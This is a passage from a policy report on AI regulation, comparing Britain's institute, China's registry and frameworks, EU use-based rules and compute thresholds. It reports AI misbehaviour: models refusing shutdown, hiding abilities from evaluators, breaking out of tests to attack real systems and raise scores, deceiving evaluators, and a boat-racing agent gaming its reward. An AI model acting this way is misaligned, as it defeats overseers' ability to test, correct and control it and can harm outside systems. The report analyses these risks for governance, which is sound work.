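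The British institute's main weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also stress in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator, and they identify ten gaps in Britain's framework. The government has no statutory right to inspect models, does not require incident reports and cannot halt a deployment. It also has no settled way to act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), had told the committee in September that the government was still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond.

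Legal powers can take longer to acquire than technical expertise. Britain assembled the experts in three years and still lacks the powers. The EU gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. This strengthens one part of the stepping-stone claim. If legal powers are the slow part, a government whose existing agencies already hold broad powers has a valuable head start, as California did.

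Regulators also need people who know how to use their powers. If an evaluator discovers that a model can break into a hospital's network, someone has to establish what the company knew, put the evidence in a form that a court will accept and write an order the company can't easily overturn. The AI Office's orders could include taking a model off the European market, according to 高. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively. In August, Mackenzie Arnold, who leads LawAI's American policy work, called for mandatory incident reports backed by an ability to investigate serious cases.

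Chatbot regulators and frontier institutes can complement each other, but the case for this is limited because a government could recruit a frontier institute's investigators just as easily from a competition authority, a tax office or an aviation regulator. It could also give the institute its own powers and let the staff learn by using them.

Combining the agencies can also leave the evaluators with less information. Developers share unreleased models with the British institute partly because it can't fine them. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is also the central national enforcer of the AI Act. LawAI points out that a developer might fear that the agency would use information shared in confidence to ask the Commission to begin enforcement. It suggests that the institute should share general findings with the two regulators but withhold confidential details about particular developers.

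Pilots who use NASA's aviation reporting system are still answerable to the FAA for accidents and deliberate violations. A German institute that never passed on evidence of a serious danger would give developers far more protection than that. Industry groups are among those asking for a strict separation between evaluation and enforcement, and they have an interest in an evaluator that can't punish them. A sensible arrangement would protect routine disclosures but set out in advance which findings the institute must report to a regulator.

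### Competition for the same people

The best-documented competitor for evaluators is the AI industry. LawAI cites a salary survey in which pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen 45% since 2023. In the United States, IFP puts the top salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington at $195,200 and thinks senior researchers would need special arrangements that pay more. German rules generally stop federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn, so LawAI suggests setting up the institute as a state-owned company with an exemption like the one Germany's innovation agency has. The British institute pays more than the rest of the civil service but less than private companies.

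These limits also affect present-harm regulators, often more severely, because few have special pay rules for AI experts. A government that exempts only its frontier institute from them might draw technologists away from its privacy or consumer agency, which would transfer expertise but leave the older agency worse off. None of the four governments has published figures showing whether this has happened.

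There is better evidence of competition for money. In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help its existing regulators prepare for AI, a tenth of what it had given the frontier taskforce. In the United States, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a 2027 budget request that would raise the testing centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million and cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The centre would gain $17 million while the laboratory programmes lost almost $115 million, so the centre's growth can't be the main cause of the cut. However, IFP suggests that NIST could shift money to the centre from its other work, partly because the centre's tasks now overlap with those of the agency's information technology laboratory. That laboratory also does work such as measuring racial differences in the accuracy of face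 recognition, so a shift could take money from research on present harms.

A frontier body has to choose which harms its evaluators test for. The British institute's remit already includes some present harms. When the government renamed the institute, Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reported that its focus covers AI-enabled fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The government left bias out. Some work, such as red teaming, can serve more than one purpose, but a biology specialist can't easily switch to fraud. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against spreading them over jobs such as funding research or introducing AI in public services. Their warning is a judgement about management, not a measurement of any loss so far.

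More money can ease this competition without ending it. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Both will presumably try to hire from among the few biologists who understand AI.

The EU's AI Office may face the hardest choices. 高 reports that it now enforces the AI Act's bans on certain uses and its rules for general-purpose models. It has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on others' models, and tips from whistleblowers. A useful tip could help the 36 evaluators decide where to look, while many weak complaints could keep other staff from helping them. There is no public evidence yet of how much time the complaints take or whether they have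 delayed any evaluation.

National regulators are unlikely to relieve the AI Office soon. Only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact points by March 2026. Some governments were still passing the laws that assign the job, so a late notification doesn't prove that a country lacks staff. National authorities will enforce most of the rules for high-risk uses, but those rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. The AI Office therefore had to begin policing frontier models at least 16 months before national authorities could gain any experience of enforcing those rules.

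## Did China's narrow AI rules build capacity for frontier risks?

China regulated present harms first, in line with the stepping-stone claim, and has followed that order more closely than any other large government. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), led the work on binding rules for news feeds, deepfakes and chatbots between 2021 and 2023. China's first official framework to discuss AI escaping human control came out in September 2024.

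### Three rules in nineteen months

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces each rule to a particular concern. In 2017 the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were choosing what people read and the party was losing control of the public agenda. Much of the rule on recommendation algorithms, which officials finalized in December 2021, addresses that concern. For example, platforms must intervene manually to make their lists of hot topics match government priorities.

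The rule expanded to cover other harms as officials drafted it. Journalists and academics had documented how dispatch software pushed food delivery riders into dangerous work, so officials added protections for workers. A crackdown on large technology companies led them to add limits on price discrimination. The rule also gave users the right to turn off recommendations and to get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

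The second rule dealt with deepfakes, under the blander name "deep synthesis", which the technology company Tencent had promoted. Officials finished it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It technically covered most generative AI, but labels that help people spot fake videos do much less to address false or forbidden text from a chatbot. By April 2023, the CAC had drafted a third rule. The draft required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot maker knew how to guarantee. Scholars and companies debated it in public, and the final version that July was much less restrictive.

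| Rule | Main worry | Other protections | Effect on filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 2021 | Loss of party control over news and online debate | Delivery workers, shoppers, users' right to opt out | Created the algorithm registry |
| Deep synthesis, 2022 | Deepfakes and fake news | Labels, and prompts to get the consent of people whose data is edited | Extended the registry to makers of synthetic media |
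| Generative AI, 2023 | Chatbot answers that officials can't control | Limits on discrimination and on misuse of personal data | Reused the registry, and led to a second filing for whole services |

### How the registry works

A company must file if its algorithm has "public opinion" properties or could mobilise people. This rule covers news feeds and search rankings, and officials have applied it broadly. Each algorithm needs its own filing, so some companies have had to submit more than five filings for a single app.

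The public sees very little of what companies submit. The filing for the "hot search" list on the social media platform Weibo explains that the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Most of this is easy to guess. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) gives more detail, drawn from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies must list every dataset they used to train the algorithm, with its source, disclose whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment, but they apparently don't have to hand over their code.

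Nobody outside the system knows how demanding the self-assessment is. Sheehan and Du thought it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive, and that it might cover only control of public expression or might also cover misuse and attacks on the model.

For generative AI, the CAC added a separate filing that covers the whole service. A company applies through the CAC's local office, and the national office completes the filing. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has filed needs only a local registration. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that local officials were questioning companies' models in batches, often about politics, and reviewing training data.

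Companies had completed 1,245 of these generative AI filings and 955 local registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (第一财经, 2026) reported totals of 988 and 598 at the end of June, so filings rose by 257 in four months, or about three every working day. Many local offices share the work, but this pace leaves little time for the weeks of expert testing that a frontier model needs. The latest additions include three services that run on phones and one for humanlike conversation, so officials are still fitting new products into the old system.

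### Sheehan's scaffolding argument

Sheehan argued in 2023 that these narrow rules were giving China a reusable tool and regulatory know-how. The tool was the registry, which he called a kind of scaffolding for later regulation because officials writing a new rule could require companies to file there and adjust the form as needed. The know-how came from meeting companies about their filings. At the first meetings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little that ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms with metaphors. Sheehan considered such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials learned what they didn't know and whom they needed to hire.

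The argument about the tool has held up well for consumer AI. Both later rules used the registry, and the CAC published its draft on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. But some of that speed comes from the CAC's power to issue such rules without a vote in the legislature, so it might have moved nearly as fast without the registry.

Officials also seem to have gained technical knowledge. Those who needed the technology explained through metaphors in 2022 were testing large language models two years later. But this is limited evidence of capacity for frontier risks, because asking a chatbot about politics takes much less technical skill than testing whether it can break into a server.

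Sheehan also expected the narrow rules to lead to a general AI law, which China's cabinet had put on its agenda in June 2023. More than three years later, China still has no such law. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the government became much more cautious after the generative AI rules. The CAC didn't hurry to issue more binding law, and has kept its influence largely through a standards body, National Technical Committee 260.

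### What officials now write about catastrophe

The committee has published a safety framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. In the first framework, it wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control.

The second was much more specific about weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, said it contained perhaps the most detailed Chinese acknowledgement so far that training a modern model gives it knowledge with military uses. The committee worried that terrorists could use AI to retrieve information about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data. It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations to address loss of control.

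The third, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out two months after the Hugging Face incident. It describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators, or break out of a test into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last behavior closely matches what OpenAI's agents did. The committee also added autonomous cyberattacks, including attacks by an agent pursuing a legitimate task, and asked whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

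Senior officials talk about the same dangers. According to *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (央视新闻, 2026), a CAC official at a press conference on 1 September 2026 listed algorithmic discrimination, extreme loss of control, the hacking skills of frontier models and easier entry into sensitive biological research among the problems China faces. One agency is thus considering present harms and catastrophic risk together, as supporters of the stepping-stone claim hope.

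However, none of the three frameworks is law. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes the newest as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, even though nobody has to follow it. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They had reason to, since the committee published a draft plan for standards only four months after the first framework. But the first standards to take effect were about labelling AI-generated content, which addresses a present harm that the CAC had been regulating since 2022.

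Firmer rules on frontier risks have begun to appear, mostly for agents:

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, January 2026 | A general instruction to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision | Law, but with no specific test for developers |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, including "operational loss of control" | Joint guidelines from the CAC and other bodies |
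| Agent safety standard | The safety of AI agents | Work under way since July 2026; mandatory once finished |
| Risk management standard, November 2026 | Grading an AI system's risks in four levels, with independent checks on models | Industry standard |

The standard for agents could matter most, because companies would have to obey it. ITBear, a Chinese technology news site, reported the start of work on it in July. The risk management standard is already in force but seems designed for smaller disasters. The highest of its four levels, "severe", covers events such as an organisation's key business stopping or its critical data leaking, according to Yicai. A company could grade its risks correctly on that scale without considering whether its model might help to kill thousands of people.

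### Do officials use the filing system for these risks?

There is no public evidence that China's narrow AI rules built capacity for frontier risks. In its November 2026 notice, the CAC still required services to file if they had public opinion properties or the capacity to mobilise people. Those tests measure a service's influence over an audience, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A popular chatbot that discusses the news would have to file, for example. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory does not have to file a model that can design pathogens if only its staff use it.

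The tests for services that do file are mainly about content. In 2024 Committee 260 published requirements that companies use to prepare for the CAC's review, including a list of 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and nine concern discrimination, while most of the others involve business misconduct or harm to individuals, such as privacy breaches. Companies must test their model on a sample of questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. In the same document, the committee asked companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these risks.

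Regulators could extend the refusal test to weapons by adding questions, and companies already have the filters and staff for it. But a 95% refusal rate is a low pass mark for a catastrophic risk. If a model had a 5% chance of answering each dangerous question, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The test is also run with the model's safeguards on. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, and users may be able to remove the safeguards.

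The list of datasets that companies have been giving the CAC since 2022 may be the most useful part of the old system. Committee 260 wants developers to keep weapons material out of training data, and an official could check the lists for sources likely to contain it. This would catch only a developer that used an obviously dangerous source and reported it, but it would take almost no work. The CAC has not announced any such check.

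Chinese experts describe gaps in testing that cover most of what a frontier regulator would want to check. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央视新闻, 2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical centre, who thinks China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Hu Naying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), wrote in October 2026 that methods were still lacking for testing models during development, testing for dangerous forms of autonomy and monitoring models after release.

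### What did carry over

The organisations that worked on China's narrow AI rules have carried over to frontier risks better than the registry has. In 2023 Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content, its speciality, but it has guided all three frameworks. Committee 260 writes both the content tests and the guidance on loss of control. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, worked closely with the CAC on AI governance in the early years. Hu says it has now tried to reproduce the recent break-outs in its own tests, and that some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions.

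CAICT's tests are the best Chinese evidence for the stepping-stone claim, because an institute that helped with the early work is now studying one of the most serious frontier risks. The tests don't prove the early work was necessary, because CAICT already employed technical experts, and Britain built a testing institute without a registry or years of chatbot rules. China also has a newer body for frontier risks, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to leading figures in the field.

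The industry ministry's other publicly known project is closer to the old concerns. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led test of large models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

Events abroad may explain the frontier frameworks better than the registry does. Each edition followed a change in the technology, and the newest draws on publicly reported incidents. A government with no algorithm rules could have written much the same text. The earlier rules may have given China a quicker way to act on it, since a company already has to complete a filing before it offers a new chatbot to the public. If the CAC decided to ask for the results of a hacking test, it could add the question to an existing form, and companies would have a reason to answer.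 This option is valuable, but as far as anyone outside the government can tell, China has not yet used it.

### Can other governments learn from it?

China's record is hard to judge because the CAC publishes the names of approved services but not the self-assessments, its own test results or its reasons for rejecting a company. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese reviewers may have seen similar behaviour earlier, or may never have looked for it. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic wants.

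Political control has also shaped officials' skills. Sheehan and Singer conclude that controlling sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they don't expect this to change. Some of the CAC's growing expertise is therefore in censorship, and an official can become very good at finding forbidden opinions in a chatbot's answers without learning how to test the chatbot on virology.

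China's system of government also affected which skills its regulators developed. The CAC drafts the rules, runs the filing system and decides what "security" means, and companies have little prospect of overturning its decisions in court. Its officials have therefore had less practice defending an order against a well-funded opponent, one of the most useful skills California's consumer lawyers brought to the OpenAI case. Companies still had some influence, and persuaded officials to soften the generative AI rules before they were finished.

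Sheehan thinks other countries can learn from the structure of the rules even if they reject the content. The registry's design, a standard form with a private version for officials and a short one for the public, would work in a democracy. An American agency could use it to ask frontier developers about their training data, their hacking tests and the models they keep for internal use, without starting with news feeds. That would be much easier to defend in court than using it to police political speech, which would quickly lose.

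## Are use-based rules a poor fit for general-purpose AI?

A Chinese developer must file a chatbot with regulators if it could sway public opinion, but does not have to file a more dangerous model that only its own staff use. Any law that regulates particular uses of AI can leave a similar gap. Rules for models or companies can close some of that gap, though they miss other harms and can go out of date faster.

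### One model in three jobs

Suppose a large company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A European retailer uses the model to rank job applicants, and an 11-year-old uses it at home as a maths tutor. The company's engineers also run it as a coding agent on their internal network, where it can edit the software that trains the next model.

Use-based rules impose the most duties for the ranking tool. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for applying the AI Act, classes software that ranks or filters applicants as high-risk. Its provider will have to manage its risks, examine its training data for bias and keep technical records, and the retailer will have to assign someone competent to oversee it. Legislators have delayed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same model would be exempt if the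 retailer used it only to schedule interviews, and outside the category if an applicant used it to improve her CV. Colorado's replacement AI law, due to take effect in January 2027, also bases duties on use. They apply when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

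Whether the tutor is high-risk depends on how people use its output. In the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide grades, but a language app that students choose for themselves and that leads to no qualification is not. The child's tutor would therefore not be high-risk at first, but would become so if her school began using its reports to grade her, even if nobody had changed the software.

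Europe's high-risk duties wouldn't apply to the coding agent, because writing software isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Yet the agent has the most direct route to a catastrophe, because it could weaken the company's monitoring or tamper with the next model.

A model-based rule treats the three settings much more alike. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft. These duties apply whether customers use the model for hiring or for homework. They should also help with the coding agent, because the company sells the same model to the public. If the company had used the model only internally, it would be less certain that the EU duties applied.

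An entity-based rule would apply to a company because of its size or spending. It could require regular reports on all the company's models, and on things like which engineers may give an agent access to training software. Under California's SB 53, the public will see little of what developers report about internal use. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries sent to the state confidential.

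| Setting | Use-based rule | Model-based rule | Entity-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Bias checks, records and human oversight | The developer tests for dangerous abilities; the retailer owes nothing | The developer reports on its risks and precautions; the retailer owes nothing |
| Tutors a child at home | Usually none, unless another law covers children's chatbots | The same tests | The same reports |
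| Writes code on the developer's network | None | The same tests, if the law covers internal deployment | The same reports, plus staff access, security and sabotage |

Only the use-based rule does much to help a rejected applicant, but it does nothing about the coding agent. A government worried about both would need more than one kind of rule.

### Why use is a poor trigger

Officials can classify a medical scanner by its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model is meant for almost anything. The AI Act deals with this partly by shifting responsibility to companies that adapt a general system for a high-risk use. A retailer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, can become the "provider" of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original developer must normally give the retailer the information it needs, unless the developer has clearly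 stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that puts this restriction in its terms of service could therefore leave the retailer responsible for a model it can't inspect.

Legislators can try to avoid gaps by defining the covered uses broadly, but broad definitions also cover many harmless uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that under the Texas bill, HB 1709, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That reading is plausible, since the European Commission counts AI that targets job advertisements at particular social media users as high-risk.

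Use-based rules also require many organisations to assess risks they can do little to fix. Suppose 10,000 employers use the same model and each spends 40 hours assessing its risks. Together they spend 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work, and none of them can retrain the model. The developer could do much of that assessment once and fix the problems it found. Each employer would still need to check its own hiring process, which is a much smaller job.

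Some dangers develop before a model reaches its users, so even an expert user would look for them too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a tendency to deceive would probably arise during training, and that users would have little ability to detect it. Users might also be the ones deceived. A retailer's impact assessment, for example, is unlikely to reveal that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

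The legal scholar Noam Kolt made a broader version of this case in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argued that American and European proposals mainly addressed immediate risks and left gaps around general-purpose systems, the spread and misuse of AI, and damage to social and political institutions. He argued that market pressure wouldn't fill these gaps, because developers race to improve performance and don't pay for harm spread across society. Ordinary risk analysis wouldn't fill them either, in his view, because it encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to measure.

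Kolt also explained why a list of known uses is a poor guide to what a model can do. People observe only the abilities they test for, and some appear suddenly. One model went from complete failure on a set of logic and maths questions to almost perfect accuracy just by being trained for longer. A law that applied only once someone used such an ability would take effect after the developer had created it, and possibly after someone had copied it.

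Kolt wrote about the AI Act when it was still a proposal. The EU has since added duties for general-purpose models, which narrows the first of these gaps. Kolt also did not want governments to stop regulating bias or privacy. He recommended using several strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, experimenting continually, and giving more weight to the worst outcomes in cost-benefit analysis.

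*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and influential account of the alternative. It proposed safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting so that officials could see what was under development, and enforcement that might include licences. The rules would cover models that could have dangerous abilities, even if nobody had yet found any, because precautions such as risk assessment have to come before anyone knows whether a model has them. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who might be expected to favour rules that large laboratories could afford. But the paper also said that the risks of current AI needed urgent attention, and presented frontier regulation as an addition to that work.

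### What use-based rules do better

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation. Their example, in a 2024 essay, was a model asked to write a persuasive email, which lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that most defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, in places such as email filters. They also warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, and they would rather make society resilient.

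The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of their criticisms of model-centred governance compelling, though it doesn't try to settle the debate. Ball and Ramakrishnan start from much the same premise, that safety depends on the systems around a model, but conclude that for frontier AI, regulators should watch the developer, because the developer builds and controls most of those systems.

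The phishing example applies well to a person misusing a public product, but less well to the coding agent, because its developer is also its user and it could cause harm that nobody intended. Email filters and other outside defences might still limit the damage, as Hugging Face's security staff did in July, but only the developer can stop the agent itself.

Judging how an AI system is used also requires knowledge that AI specialists may lack. An official has to understand how schools assess pupils to distinguish an AI tutor that affects grades from one that helps with practice. An official at a chemicals regulator could see a danger that a frontier AI regulator would miss. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who asked a narrow drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues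 exclude narrow systems like this one from their definition of frontier AI and suggest more targeted regulation for them. A rule for chemical design software would be a use-based rule that addresses a catastrophic risk.

Use-based rules also become more important as powerful models spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. As costs fall, a law that covers every model above a fixed level of ability will eventually apply to small companies and perhaps to individuals, whom no agency could realistically supervise.

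Bernardi and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for dangerous AI abilities that they can't contain. For a power grid, this could mean detecting intruders better to deter attacks, giving defenders AI tools to block them, and keeping spare equipment and repair plans for attacks that succeed. They propose these measures as a complement to controls on models. An energy regulator would have to make grid operators do most of this work. When anyone can download a model, duties on the likely targets may be more useful than duties on the developer.

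This gives the stepping-stone claim some support, but only for certain agencies. Regulators of power, water, hospitals and banks can require the organisations they supervise to withstand an attack, while an agency that checks hiring software can't do much about a blackout.

Another defence of the existing approach is that old, general laws may last longer than new ones about a particular technology. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues that new inventions tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, well-organised companies influence what they write, and agencies take a long time to amend the result. Laws on fraud, injury and contracts avoid much of this because judges apply them to new technologies case by case.

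California's suit against OpenAI fits this argument well. But Dickinson's reasoning counts equally against a special statute on hiring software and one on frontier models, and general law applies mostly after something has gone wrong.

### Training compute and what it misses

When legislators chose training compute as a trigger, developers improved their models mostly by making them larger and training them on more data. Caputo (2025) explains that this made progress fairly predictable. Regulators could see which companies were buying the resources for a very large training run and roughly estimate how capable the model would be. But by early 2025, Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

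Developers had found other ways to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This can add a lot of ability with much less compute than the original training. A developer can also let a model work longer on each question. This uses inference compute, which doesn't count toward a training-compute threshold. The coding agent in the example might miss a security flaw after a minute of work but find it after a day, with the same training compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one and gains some of its ability with little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release.

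It has also become harder to say what counts as training. Suppose a developer records the following:

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating artificial training data | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Experiments the developer abandoned | 1.2 × 10^25 |

These numbers are invented. If only the first two rows count, the total is 9.5 × 10^25, just under a threshold of 10^26. If every row counts, the total is 1.15 × 10^26, and the developer must meet all the duties. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly settles what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends also counting data preparation, abandoned branches and the larger models used in distillation, because developers could otherwise leave out much of their work and stay below the threshold.

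A compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at once. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed it, while better methods let developers build dangerous models below it.

Defenders of thresholds want them to have a more limited role. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using them only to choose which models officials should test, with any restrictions depending on the results. Anderljung and colleagues likewise treated compute as an initial way to find models worth examining. This is a sensible use of a rough measure, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than an unnecessary ban. However, it doesn't help officials find dangerous models that are too small to meet the threshold.

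A law could instead apply whenever a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for one. Officials still rely heavily on the companies' own research to learn what frontier models can do, so they could lose their best source of warnings.

### When the trigger is the company

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a company could cross the $1 billion line through either last year's research spending or the research spending it plans for this year. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

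This design also removes the need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a public report before a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawyers could dispute which changes are substantial. Under an entity-based rule, the company could report at fixed intervals on any important new ability in any of its systems, regardless of how it labels them.

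Some risks also come from a combination of models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a powerful agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it. Each might pass its own test, but together they could help someone plan a biological attack. A regulator who examined the company as a whole would be more likely to notice this risk.

A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing $1.5 billion of research among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. They also think the trick would be obvious, since so few developers work at the frontier. They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers. They say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, but suggest strengthening critical infrastructure,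 a position close to that of Bernardi and colleagues. A spending threshold could also become outdated if AI agents make research much cheaper, since a company might then reach the frontier for far less than $1 billion.

### When a rule stops serving its purpose

Compute and spending are both proxies, measures that stand in for something harder to observe. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Winter and Bullock use the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't achieve the rule's purpose. They borrow the idea from AI safety. OpenAI researchers once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to try to win. Instead, the agent drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly while it crashed into other boats and caught fire.

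A proxy can still be worth using. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. A proxy becomes a problem when its connection to the risk weakens and the rule isn't updated.

American controls on exports of powerful computers are the closest precedent for compute thresholds. The government wanted to keep other countries from using supercomputers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the limit repeatedly, including three times in 2000, until it reached 85,000 million, about 436 times the original figure, or roughly a doubling every year. By then the limit was of little use, because anyone could link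 many cheap computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

AI agents could weaken compute thresholds in a similar way. A law might exempt a small model because one copy isn't dangerous, but a developer can run hundreds of copies together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do more together than any one alone.

Other laws have failed because of their definitions. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition was so loose that it included many new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Legislators had to repeal it and start again. The 1992 home-recording law was too narrow. It excluded recordings stored on computer drives, so a court held that it did not cover an early MP3 player, while accepting that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

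Broad wording isn't a complete solution, as Winter and Bullock show with the federal law against computer hacking. The law forbids access "without authorization", which, read literally, could make it a crime to share a password with a partner or check social media at work against company policy. Courts eventually narrowed the law, but prosecutors had already brought cases of this kind. The example is a reason to be less confident in general rules than Dickinson is, though it involves a statute and Dickinson mainly defends judge-made law.

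Use-based rules also rely on proxies. The AI Act uses its list of high-risk uses as a proxy for where AI is likely to do serious harm. For the 11-year-old, the test is whether a tutor affects her grades, which wouldn't identify a tutor that encourages her to hurt herself. Bias audits have the same weakness, because an employer can publish an acceptable ratio without treating applicants fairly.

### How to keep a rule useful

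Legislators can let an agency update the definitions. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced AI training chips to China. Nvidia then altered two chips to fit within the limits and sold those instead. A year later the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to the altered chips, and waived the normal waiting period so that the change took effect in less than a week. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law.

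The Institute for Law & AI told California officials in 2025 that some threshold is necessary and that any threshold will become obsolete, so a plan for updating it matters as much as the first number. But an agency that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, so a government friendly to the industry could exempt most companies from the law without a vote.

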